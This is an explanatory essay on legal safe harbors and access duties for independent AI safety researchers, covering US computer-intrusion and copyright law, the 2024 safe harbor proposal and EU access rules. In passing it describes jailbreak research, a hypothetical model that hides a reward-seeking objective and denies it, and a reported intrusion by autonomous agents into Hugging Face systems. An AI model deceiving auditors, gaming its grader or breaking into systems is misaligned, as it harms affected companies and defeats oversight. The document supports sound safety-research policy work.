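# Liability exemptions and access duties for independent AI safety research

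## Permission to test a model and the means to test it

Independent AI safety researchers study AI models without being hired or paid by the developer, and they choose their own questions. They look for ways around a model's safeguards, dangerous knowledge, bias, and signs that a model behaves differently under test than in ordinary use. Much of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A few companies build these models, and most keep the inner workings secret.

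Law can help such researchers in two ways. A liability exemption, which many writers call a safe harbor, is a rule or promise that nobody will sue, prosecute or penalise a researcher for good-faith testing, which aims to find and fix flaws and takes care to avoid harm. An access duty is a legal obligation on the developer to let specified outsiders examine a model, its records or its staff's work. People often discuss the two together, but an exemption protects researchers without obliging the developer to give them access.

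### Where the model sits and how far outsiders can reach

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, look inside it and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps them on servers it controls. Users send questions through an app, or programs send them through an application programming interface (API), and the servers run the model and send back only text. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can download an open-weight model such as DeepSeek or Qwen and study it without asking permission. But competition has made companies more secretive about their data and designs, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), and outside researchers often have to work from a deployed system's answers alone.

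The usual terms for degrees of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets them out for AI. Black-box access allows a researcher only to send inputs to a model and read its outputs. That is enough to try a thousand phrasings and see which ones get a chatbot to answer a question it should refuse. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, noted in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that it may also be enough for a researcher who suspects unlawful discrimination in an application's decisions.

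White-box access lets a researcher inspect or modify a model's weights and internal computations. She can read activations (the intermediate numbers the model produces on its way to an answer), compute gradients (how a result would change if a number inside the model or in its input changed slightly) and fine-tune the model (train it further on her own examples). Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, she can only collect conversations and look for pandering in them. White-box access also lets her train a small classifier to predict, from the activations, whether the user has identified as conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, she has stronger evidence that the model will not adjust its answers to the user's politics, even in conversations she hasn't tested.

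Contextual access, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, covers a model's training data, code, logs and internal test results, as well as staff who can answer questions. It lets a researcher trace a fault to its origin. For example, audits of widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that earlier checks had missed. Querying the finished model could not have shown which files that material came from.

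Grey-box access covers a broad range of partial access to a model's internals, between black-box and white-box access, and writers disagree about its limits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes access to the model's chain of thought, the working that it writes out before an answer, as grey-box. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes it as black-box. That paper also classes fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, whereas Casper and colleagues class it as white-box. A statute that promised researchers "grey-box access" without defining the term would invite a dispute over every kind of access whose classification is unsettled.

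The paper by Charnock and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to define the levels. It distinguishes between access to the model, information about the model, and time, any of which an evaluator may or may not get, and combines them into three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries before release, including to training checkpoints and to a version without harmlessness training; raw chain of thought; safety filters on or off | Topics left out of the training data, system prompt, list of safeguards, assertions about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
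| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, and the probability it gives each word | Adds the methods behind the developer's tests and the settings at run time | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Adds full activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator specifies, and direct inspection of the safety filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

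The levels address a gap in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to what the code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. As far as they could tell from public documents in January 2026, actual practice lagged behind. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

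Even AL1, the lowest access level, goes well beyond what the public gets. Ordinary subscribers, including independent researchers with paid accounts, cannot switch off the safety filters, query a version without harmlessness training or see the model before its release. The developer invited the evaluators who can do these things. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) states that examining anything deeper than inputs, outputs and visible behaviour requires the cooperation of whoever holds the model.

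Developers have reasons to withhold that cooperation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. Outsiders may also lack computing power or be limited in how many queries they can run. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) treat both as separate resources that can sometimes make up for a shallower view of the model.

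### The claims a developer could bring

A researcher who has some access to a model can still get into legal trouble for how she uses it. The legal claims below mostly arise under US law, which has been the main focus of the debate over exemptions.

The most readily available legal claim against a researcher is breach of contract, because everyone who opens an account must accept the terms of service. If the terms forbid trying to bypass safeguards, a researcher who tries is in breach, and the developer can close her account or sue. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes how Midjourney, which runs an image generator, twice banned an author who had reported that the generator reproduced protected material. The company then added a warning to its terms that users who try to violate intellectual property rights could face legal action or a permanent ban.

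A second possible claim is misappropriation of trade secrets, which a developer could bring against a researcher who obtained them by improper means or published them in breach of a confidence. A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The law firm Mayer Brown includes the values of a model's weights among the things that can qualify. A researcher could come close to misappropriation without breaking into anything, because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to its words may be able to work out the model's size and architecture.

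The main US computer-intrusion law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids access to a computer without authorisation or in excess of it. The Supreme Court read the act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but NTIA noted that independent researchers still feared it. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would not prosecute harmless, good-faith security research under the act, according to Dark Reading's *Library of Congress Offers AI Legal Guidance to Researchers*. That policy does not prevent companies from suing researchers, and research on bias or deception may not count as "security" research.

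Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans the circumvention of technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. In 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that the ban probably does not cover jailbreak prompts (prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards) or new accounts that researchers open after being suspended. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) agreed about the accounts but disagreed about jailbreaks that extract the hidden instructions a developer gives its model. The Office reconsiders exemptions every three years, and its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* sets a deadline of December 7, 2026 for the first comments on ten proposed classes.

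Finally, a developer might invoke copyright itself against someone who copies its code or documents. It is unsettled whether copyright also protects the weights. Copyright protects human expression, and Sousa e Silva (2024), in *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, points out that an automated process, not a person, generates a model's weights. He asks whether the law might protect them as databases instead. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, assigns copyright to the human-written code and trade secret protection to the weights. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* doubts that either body of law fits and regards contract as the last real defence. Section 1201 also depends on this question because it guards access to copyrighted works. If weights are not such works, the section does not cover a lock that protects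 only weights.

### Privilege and claim-right

A distinction that the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld drew in 1913 helps explain how an exemption affects these claims and what it leaves unchanged. He complained that lawyers used the word "right" for quite different relations between people. If I have a privilege to do something, I do you no wrong by doing it, but my privilege imposes no duty on anyone else. If I have a claim-right against you, you owe it to me to do something and you wrong me if you don't. Hohfeld illustrated a privilege with a shrimp salad whose owners tell a guest that he may eat it if he can, but don't promise to stay out of his way. The guest does no wrong by eating the salad, but the owners are free to lock it in a refrigerator.

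A liability exemption is a privilege. It removes the researcher's duty not to do certain things, such as sending jailbreak prompts or publishing the model's responses, but the developer can still refuse access to its servers. An access duty gives someone a claim-right, which legally requires the developer to act, for example by opening an interface, producing a record or admitting a visitor to a secure room.

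The Justice Department's statement is weaker than a true privilege because the conduct remains a crime and prosecutors have only said how they will enforce the law. A technical safe harbor, in which a developer promises not to suspend or throttle the accounts of good-faith researchers, is somewhat stronger because it puts a duty on the developer, but that duty covers only accounts that researchers already have.

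A claim-right also needs more drafting than a privilege. A privilege can be general ("good-faith testing is no breach"), but a duty to give access must specify what is to be accessed, by whom and on what terms. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) offers one way to specify this, by setting out which part of the model is covered (weights, code, training data, outputs), what the outsider may do with it (sample, inspect, fine-tune, modify) and which group she belongs to. The claim-right may not belong to researchers at all. If a statute obliges a developer to open its records to a regulator, an independent researcher gains nothing she can enforce.

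### A researcher who cannot lose in court

Suppose a researcher suspects that a closed model has a hidden objective. She thinks it learned in training to seek high scores from the software that graded its answers, and that it also learned to deny this. Suppose also that she has every legal exemption she could ask for. The developer has waived its terms of service and its trade secret claims, Congress has amended the computer-intrusion and copyright statutes in her favour, and prosecutors have agreed in writing not to charge her.

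Through the chat window, the researcher can ask the model about its aims, but her hypothesis predicts that it will deny having the one she suspects. She can also send thousands of prompts and hope for a slip. The study she designed would compare activations on questions where the grader's preferences and the user's interests diverge, fine-tune the model to see whether the denial gives way, and search the training data for documents that could have taught it about the grader. She cannot begin because every step needs something on the developer's servers, and the developer has no duty to reply to her email. This kind of access can affect what an audit finds. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data found a hidden objective and a team with only an API did not.

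If a researcher is testing an open-weight model, she has the weights on her own machine, and an exemption from liability may remove the last obstacle to most of her plan. It would not let her search the training data, which developers of open-weight models do not always publish. If the model is closed and the developer has a duty to give her access, but she has no exemption, she can run her tests but may then face a claim over what she publishes. She might therefore not dare to release her report.

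In the same 2024 proceeding, researchers asked for an exemption from section 1201 to study harmful outputs of generative AI. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, recommended refusal. She found that the harms they described came from the platforms' control over their own services and not from section 1201, so an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns", according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024). Her finding covers only that statute, and she did not decide whether contract or computer-intrusion law deters anyone. Her reasoning is consistent with Hohfeld's account of a privilege, which permits an act but does not oblige anyone else to make it possible.

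### Three positions and what divides them

One camp would exempt safety researchers from liability. Its best-known text, a 2024 proposal by academic researchers for a legal and technical safe harbor, assumes that much valuable testing requires only an ordinary account and no fear of reprisal. Another camp would require developers to give researchers access. It can point to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which already requires very large online platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data. A third position favors the current practice, in which developers give outsiders access on negotiated terms. Under this practice, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, access "remains dependent on developer discretion", and the terms can be restrictive. Three outside researchers investigated after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that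 hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions set beforehand, and could not query the main model involved.

Which position looks best depends on matters of fact and law that people in this debate often take for granted. An exemption imposes little burden and may be enough if fear of lawsuits is what holds research back, but it will change little if the obstacle is lack of access to the model. The case for a duty to provide access is weaker if deeper access reveals little more than patient prompting does, and weaker still if compelled access has gone badly where legislators have tried it, above all with online platforms. Even a duty that looks right on all these points could fail because of trade secret law, constitutional limits on what a state may demand of a company, or the risk that someone uses the required access to steal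 the weights.

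## The case for exempting researchers from liability

Anyone with an email address and a credit card can open an account with most large AI companies, and many people who could find serious faults in a model are already its customers. Supporters of an exemption argue that these people hold back because the company could enforce the contract they accepted when they signed up. If the company or a legislature removed that threat, they could start work the same day.

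*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), a memo on US policy, says that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban the independent researchers who expose flaws. In ordinary computer security, by contrast, Congress encourages companies to reward and protect outsiders who report faults.

Supporters see several advantages in exemptions over granted access. Nobody has to select the researchers, whereas a developer that reviews applications for access can favor applicants who share its outlook. An exemption depends on what a researcher does, so it protects hostile and friendly critics on the same terms. It is also cheap, because the developer gives up the right to bring some lawsuits but doesn't have to build an interface or assign staff. And it applies immediately to every model the public can use, even if the developer never responds to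 researchers.

Supporters have in mind critics such as the artist Reid Southen, whom Midjourney banned twice after he reported that its image generator reproduced protected material. According to the record before the U.S. Copyright Office, he opened two more accounts to finish the work, and Midjourney banned those as well and kept his subscription fees. The company would have been unlikely to invite him to run that test. Southen later co-wrote the best-known proposal for a safe harbor.

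### What the 2024 proposal asks of companies

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and 21 colleagues (2024), proposed that AI companies make two voluntary commitments. (Red teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses.) Both commitments would cover research into any behavior that a company's usage policy forbids, including hate speech and successful jailbreaks. Some companies already had safe harbors, but these were mostly limited to traditional security faults, such as a stranger getting into someone's account.

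The first commitment is a legal safe harbor. The company promises not to threaten or bring legal action against anyone who does good-faith research within its published rules for reporting flaws. Under the draft wording, the company will not sue under section 1201, the ban on circumventing access controls. It regards the research as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so it cannot later call it an intrusion. It also waives, for that research only, any term of service that would forbid the work. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will make it known that she acted in good faith.

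In return, the researcher accepts conditions that are already common in computer security. She tests only systems the company has declared open to testing. She reports flaws promptly and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if releasing them would break the law. She avoids disrupting the service or harming its users. If she comes across other people's data, she stops, reports it and deletes her copies.

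Longpre and colleagues propose an exemption that does not require researchers to get approval in advance. This feature comes from a 2022 proposal by Abdo and colleagues for research on social media platforms. If the company later accuses a researcher of misuse, she has to show that she followed the rules, in court if necessary. Longpre and colleagues argue that malicious users would gain nothing from the exemption, because they would fail the same test and remain liable.

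The most important condition, according to the authors, is that the company must not be the only judge of good faith. When they wrote, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this. Such a promise gives a critic little protection, because the company she has embarrassed can decide that it does not apply to her.

Under the second commitment, the technical safe harbor, the company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and it does not restrict a study because the findings might hurt its interests. Anyone it suspends can appeal, and it reinstates researchers it suspended wrongly.

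Researchers and attackers may send the same prompts, and Longpre and colleagues offer two ways to deal with this. Companies could accept people vouched for in advance by universities, nonprofits or the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that shares computing resources with researchers. Each institution would issue traceable access keys and answer for any misuse. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its user data. A company unwilling to share control over who gets access could instead run an appeals process and publish its criteria and decisions.

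The paper acknowledges that a company can waive only its own civil claims, so prompting an image generator to produce child sexual abuse material may still be a crime whatever the company has promised. It recommends that governments issue guidance on such testing and accepts that a guarantee against prosecution may need a statute.

### How good the evidence of deterrence is

The terms of service are the firmest evidence because anyone can read them. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms for popular systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney, prohibited much of the testing that had already exposed flaws in AI models. The terms also let developers close accounts without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. Of the seven companies whose policies they compared, they found evidence of an appeals process at only three. Midjourney warned in its terms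 that if users knowingly infringed intellectual property at the company's expense, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

The evidence on suspensions is thinner. To the authors' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can check little apart from Southen's case. It also describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

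The remaining evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. Some researchers waited for someone else to go first and copied that person's methods. Others shared sensitive findings only with close contacts, or studied tamer material, such as text when images would have been more revealing. The authors concede that their sample is skewed towards people who pursued safety research and leaves out those who gave up or never started. It may therefore understate deterrence, but it can't show how many studies researchers abandoned.

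Supporters also wrote an open letter. The Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics told the Copyright Office that its large number of signatories showed a "high likelihood of chilling effect" (HPC and Joint Academic Researchers, *Ex Parte Letter*, 2024). But a signature shows that someone shares the concern, and is only weak evidence that they dropped a project because of it.

### What companies have promised since

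OpenAI read an early draft of the proposal and, before it was published, extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research," although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope remained unclear. Nearly a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. IBM (2025) issued a safe harbor policy in the same month, but defined the protected work as testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability," so a researcher studying political bias would have to argue that bias is a vulnerability.

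In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programs through which businesses reward outsiders for reporting flaws, announced a framework meant to set a common standard (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it treat good-faith AI research as authorised and refrain from legal action. They also grant researchers limited exemptions from their terms of service and support them if a third party brings a claim over authorised work.

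The accompanying guidance, HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, partly meets the condition that Longpre and colleagues cared about most. Under the guidance, the company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and it may not withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides cannot agree, they should look to best practices and standards, but the guidance does not name anyone to settle the dispute.

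A company can adopt the framework and still leave much AI research unprotected. HackerOne includes its older safe harbor for security research in new programs by default, but companies must opt in to the AI version. Opting in does not change which systems a program covers, so a company could display the badge while excluding its main model. The safe harbor also covers only systems that the company owns or controls. A business that builds a product on another developer's model cannot promise that the developer will tolerate the testing.

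The largest developers have generally kept tighter control of outside testing, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. OpenAI selects the members of its red-team network through applications and commissions their work, and some contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers testing for the "sole purpose" of identifying a reportable vulnerability. Researchers may do only the minimum needed to prove that the flaw exists, and they may not tell a third party or the public about it without "notice" from Anthropic, which says it wants only to coordinate the timing. Those terms suit a security flaw in a server, which one successful intrusion can prove. But a researcher measuring how often a model deceives its users may need thousands of attempts, and she could not calculate a rate if she stopped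 after the first deception.

### What prosecutors have promised

A company's promises cannot stop a criminal case, but the Department of Justice promised in its 2022 charging policy not to prosecute good-faith security research. The policy covers testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, if the researcher uses the results primarily to promote security or safety. Looking for flaws to extort a system's owner does not qualify.

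Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research." But under another part of the policy, which is not limited to security work, violating an access restriction in a website's terms of service is not enough by itself to warrant a federal charge. That part probably protects someone who jailbreaks a chatbot from her own paid account more than the clause written for security researchers does.

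Under the Justice Department's charging policy for the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime section before they bring a charge, and must inform the Deputy Attorney General if that section advises against it. But a defendant cannot enforce the policy in court, as the researcher-protection project disclose.io points out in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). A developer that wanted to punish a researcher would bring a civil suit, and Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that the policy does not affect civil suits.

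### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption

The 2024 request for an exemption from section 1201 began with a petition by Jonathan Weiss, who wanted to protect research on bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics, including several who wrote the safe harbor proposal, asked the Copyright Office to widen it to "trustworthiness" research, which would also cover other harmful outputs. Levy reported in *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* that the Library of Congress refused the request, as the Register, Shira Perlmutter, had recommended.

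In her full recommendation, Perlmutter specifically blamed the companies' terms of service and the way they enforce them. The researchers had complained of suspensions, blanket bans on their credit cards, and companies that changed a model mid-study or withdrew outputs they had previously provided. An exemption from section 1201 would leave the companies free to do all of this. In support, Perlmutter quoted Longpre and colleagues, who had written that legal safe harbors "still do not prevent account suspensions."

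Perlmutter's separate reason was that the research probably did not breach section 1201. A password controls access to a work, and a researcher who hacked past one might break the law. But the researchers in the record logged in with valid credentials, and most district courts have held that this is not circumvention, even when the user lacks permission. A rate limit only requires a user to send queries more slowly. She also found that safeguards against harmful answers do not block access to a work, because a nearly infinite variety of prompts gets past them in ordinary use.

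The evidence of deterrence did not persuade her either. Southen had completed his project, and nothing suggested that Midjourney had threatened him under section 1201. Researchers in another study had cut back their tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated jailbreak attempts led to account suspension. They did not say that fear of the law had stopped them from getting around the suspensions. Many other studies of commercial chatbots had gone ahead without apparent trouble. Supporters had not identified any project that a researcher had dropped because of section 1201.

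NTIA, which advises the Copyright Office on these exemptions, gave more weight to researchers' statements. It accepted that section 1201 deterred them in addition to the fear of losing their accounts. It also argued that breaking a user agreement may carry a lighter penalty than violating section 1201, so an exemption could help even if the contract still forbade the work. Perlmutter replied that the researchers' statements were too vague to establish this.

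Perlmutter's decision leaves the wider case for an exemption open. Suzy Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, said that it was not a judgment on the policy behind the research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Perlmutter called the research valuable and suggested that Congress might wish to act. Her findings support Longpre and colleagues in one respect. If contracts and account closures are the obstacle, an exemption from a copyright statute would not remove it, but a company could do so by waiving its terms and no longer suspending researchers.

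Perlmutter also warned that an unnecessary exemption could do harm by implying that similar conduct outside it is illegal when it probably isn't. Legislators who write a broader safe harbor face the same risk. If they protect only "good-faith safety research", a developer may argue that a journalist's casual jailbreak must be unlawful.

The U.S. Copyright Office is now considering exemptions for October 2027 to October 2030 and has set a deadline of August 24, 2026 for petitions. The existing exemption for good-faith security research is also up for renewal, and disclose.io has urged researchers who use frontier models to put that use on the record. Renewal alone may not help those who study bias. In 2024 NTIA suggested that a biased or discriminatory output might count as a security flaw, but Perlmutter declined to read the existing exemption that way. A petitioner who hopes to succeed where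 Weiss failed would do well to name a study that someone abandoned because of section 1201.

### State laws and "authorized" research

State legislators have written a good deal of frontier-AI law without addressing outside researchers. In August 2026, disclose.io reviewed ten measures in seven states, including laws in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. They require large developers to take steps such as publishing a safety framework, assessing catastrophic risks and reporting incidents. The measures create no liability for researchers, but they also contain no safe harbor for good-faith security research that uses a frontier model. Several use the phrase "good faith," but only about developers' statements or employees who report wrongdoing. New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities from developer duties when they do academic AI research, but it has no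 equivalent exemption for independent researchers.

The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, has no security-research provision either. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in the areas it covers. The European Union's code of practice does include non-retaliation terms. Draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST recommends a safe harbor for outside safety researchers, but it is voluntary and creates no legal protection.

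The review by disclose.io is mainly about people who use a model to test other systems, and identifies an indirect risk to them. A developer with a legal duty to guard against cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking. disclose.io presents this as an inference and notes that such refusals predate most of the laws. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on commercial models blocked its first attempts at forensic analysis, so its staff ran an open-weight model on their own machines. An exemption from liability would not have helped them, because the obstacle was the model's refusal.

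To reduce the risk, disclose.io wants other states to copy Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack, which covers only access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization." It also proposes a clause stating that nothing in the law requires developers to restrict good-faith security research on systems the user is authorised to test. These changes would help a consultant whose client has agreed to an intrusion test, but they would do much less for someone who wants to test the model itself, because the developer is usually the one who can authorise that.

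The Hacking Policy Council ran into this problem in 2024. Its draft exemption for AI research covered work done on a lawfully acquired device or with the authorisation of the system's owner or operator. But the evidence was about researchers testing online services without the operators' agreement. Perlmutter pointed out that a researcher with the operator's permission does not need an exemption.

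A law against stealing weights or against unauthorised distillation would raise the same difficulty. Distillation means training a new model on answers collected from someone else's, and a company doing this to a rival's model may send it a huge number of queries from many accounts. A researcher measuring how often safeguards fail may do the same, and the developer may not be able to tell the two apart from its logs. An exemption for only "authorized" research would protect the developer's chosen testers but leave uninvited researchers exposed to liability. An exemption based on the Justice Department's definition would depend on the researcher's purpose and the care she took. It would protect uninvited researchers, but a distiller would have every reason to describe its own work as research.

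### The access duty inside the technical safe harbor

Supporters present both halves of the 2024 proposal as protection from punishment, but the technical half also obliges the developer to provide a service. A developer that promises not to suspend a researcher's account is promising to keep answering her queries, which uses its computing power. Perlmutter raised this burden when she considered an exemption for research on systems whose operators had not consented. The draft commitments go further and include a research access program with independent review of proposals. A legislature that made the technical safe harbor compulsory would create an access duty limited to researchers who already had accounts.

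Supporters claim some advantages that only the legal safe harbor has. Under it, nobody has to approve researchers in advance, because a court can examine their conduct afterwards. Under the technical safe harbor, someone has to distinguish researchers from attackers while their accounts are active. Longpre and colleagues would give much of that work to universities and other trusted institutions, but they admit that companies might choose only a few partners and exclude critical ones. An artist without a university's support might have to wait for the result of an appeal.

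The technical safe harbor is also harder to reconcile with preventing misuse. A lawsuit comes after the harm, so the company loses little by waiting to see whether the user was honest, but closing an account can stop harm while it is happening. If a developer has to hesitate whenever a user claims to be doing research, an attacker can gain time by making the same claim. Having someone vouch for researchers in advance reduces that risk, but it also brings back the gatekeeper.

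Some supporters of outside scrutiny want tighter conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends "targeted safe harbors" that protect researchers and auditors only if they comply with established best practices. The proposal is also meant to avoid a liability gap, in which research causes damage and nobody has to pay for it. Such conditions may reassure developers, but researchers have not settled what good practice is, so a newcomer can't be sure of meeting the standard. Longpre and colleagues reported wide disagreement over when to notify a company and whether to publish the prompts that worked.

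Neither safe harbor gives researchers deeper access to a closed model. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that rigorous testing often requires the model's internal numbers, the version from before safety training, and a copy that doesn't change during the study. They describe their proposal as a minimum, and as a precondition for earlier or deeper access if companies choose to offer it.

### Leaked weights

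A legal defense alone would open a closed model to researchers in one situation, when someone steals the model's weights and posts them online. Anyone with enough computing power could then study the full model without using the developer's servers, and the main remaining obstacle for an honest researcher would be the law. Something similar happened in March 2023, when the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model appeared online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.

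US trade secret law can apply to people besides the thief. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person misappropriates a secret if she acquires, uses or discloses it knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means. A researcher who downloads weights after reading about their theft would struggle to claim she did not know they were stolen, and good intentions are not a general defense. The act does protect people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but that immunity would not cover months of experiments on the weights.

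She might argue that the weights are no longer secret, because the law does not protect information that has become generally known. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court accepted a similar argument about DVD-decryption code that had spread across the internet. But her argument would depend on how far the leak had spread by the time she acted, and it would be weak if she downloaded the weights in the first few hours.

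The argument for excusing her resembles one that Longpre and colleagues make about jailbreaks. When honest people obey a rule and attackers ignore it, the attackers end up knowing more about a system's weaknesses. Once criminals have the weights, a ban on research mostly stops the people who would report what they found. A legal defense limited to weights that are already public might therefore add little danger, and the research could reveal faults that the developer missed or did not disclose.

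Few people propose such a defense, for good reason. It would make stolen weights more useful and so encourage further thefts, including by employees who believed they were helping science. Each laboratory that kept a copy would be another place to steal the weights from, and the developer could not recall the copies or repair their safeguards.

The existing protections also do not extend to stolen material. Longpre and colleagues exclude conduct that is already illegal. Past section 1201 exemptions were intended for works and devices that people had acquired or accessed lawfully, and Perlmutter had "significant reservations" about going beyond that, even for queries to a company's servers. A defense for leaked weights would also depend on unpredictable security failures, and researchers could study only the models that leaked.

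## The case for a legal duty to give access

With only an exemption from liability, researchers can still study only what a developer sells or publishes, or what has been stolen from it. Supporters of an access duty object to that dependence more than to the threat of lawsuits. A researcher can estimate the risk of a lawsuit, get legal advice, ask a university for support and then go ahead, as many have done. But no researcher can study training data that a company keeps private on its servers, however much legal risk she is willing to take.

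Developers give some outside evaluators access, but they decide who gets it and what they see. That choice can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose ten teams each want to test a new model for a different danger. The developer has its own test results, so it can guess which three teams are likely to find something alarming. If it gives access only to the other seven, the public will read seven accurate and reassuring reports. Evaluators who hope to be invited back also have a reason to soften their criticism. A legal duty to give access would stop developers from refusing everyone, but whether they could still choose their evaluators would depend on the details of the law.

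A duty would also help companies that want to be more open. A developer that volunteers for deep scrutiny risks bad publicity and a delayed release, while its rivals avoid both. If a law binds every large developer, complying does not put any of them at a competitive disadvantage.

The argument is strongest for models that the public can't use. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. Outsiders have no accounts on such a model, so a promise not to punish account holders doesn't help them. A developer may invite evaluators to examine the model, but if it chooses not to, only a legal duty will give them access. Supporters think this matters because a model could cause harm without being released, by attacking other computers or escaping its developer's control.

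### The same gap in European copyright law

European copyright law has already had to deal with researchers who are free to study material but can't get access to it. Text and data mining, which uses software to find patterns in large collections of material, usually involves copying and so can infringe copyright. In 2019 the EU's Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market required member states to let research organisations, libraries and museums make those copies for scientific research. The exception is generous in some ways, since publishers cannot override it by contract and researchers may keep their copies to check their results later.

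But they may mine only works to which they have "lawful access", for example through a subscription, an open-access licence or free publication on the web. The directive does not oblige a publisher to sell a subscription, or to set a price that a university can afford. In Hohfeld's terms, the exception is a privilege, which is no use to a researcher who can't get the journal. A liability exemption for AI research written on this model could let her store and analyse every answer her account returned, even if the terms of service prohibited it, but would not oblige the developer to give her an account or any further access.

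The EU's 2001 Copyright Directive goes further, although it also bans people from breaking digital locks, as section 1201 does in the United States. A lock can prevent a library from copying a disc for preservation even when the library has the right to copy it. Article 6(4) requires member states to ensure that rightholders supply the means of using certain copyright exceptions if they have not solved the problem voluntarily. These include exceptions for libraries, for people with disabilities, and for teaching and scientific research. German law lets the person who benefits from an exception take the rightholder to court for those means. The United Kingdom, then a member state, let users complain to a minister, who could order the rightholder to act.

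Article 6(4) imposes a narrow duty to help. The user must already have legal access to the work, so a rightholder may have to unlock a copy the user has but does not have to supply one. The article also excludes works supplied to the public online, on demand, under agreed contract terms, which fairly describes how AI companies sell access to their models. The 2019 directive dropped that exclusion for text and data mining in research. A publisher that supplies journals online may therefore have to help researchers mine them, but only researchers who already subscribe.

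Neither provision gives researchers access to a closed model, and it is unsettled whether copyright covers weights. But legislators could copy the pattern of Article 6(4), leaving developers free to make their own arrangements with researchers and imposing a duty only on those that failed to make any.

### Duties to admit the government

Access duties for AI differ mainly in whether they give access to public authorities, auditors hired by the developer, or vetted researchers.

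Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself. It may do so when a company's documents are not enough to show whether it has complied with the act, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. A warning from the act's scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such an investigation. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had the power to impose these fines since August 2026.

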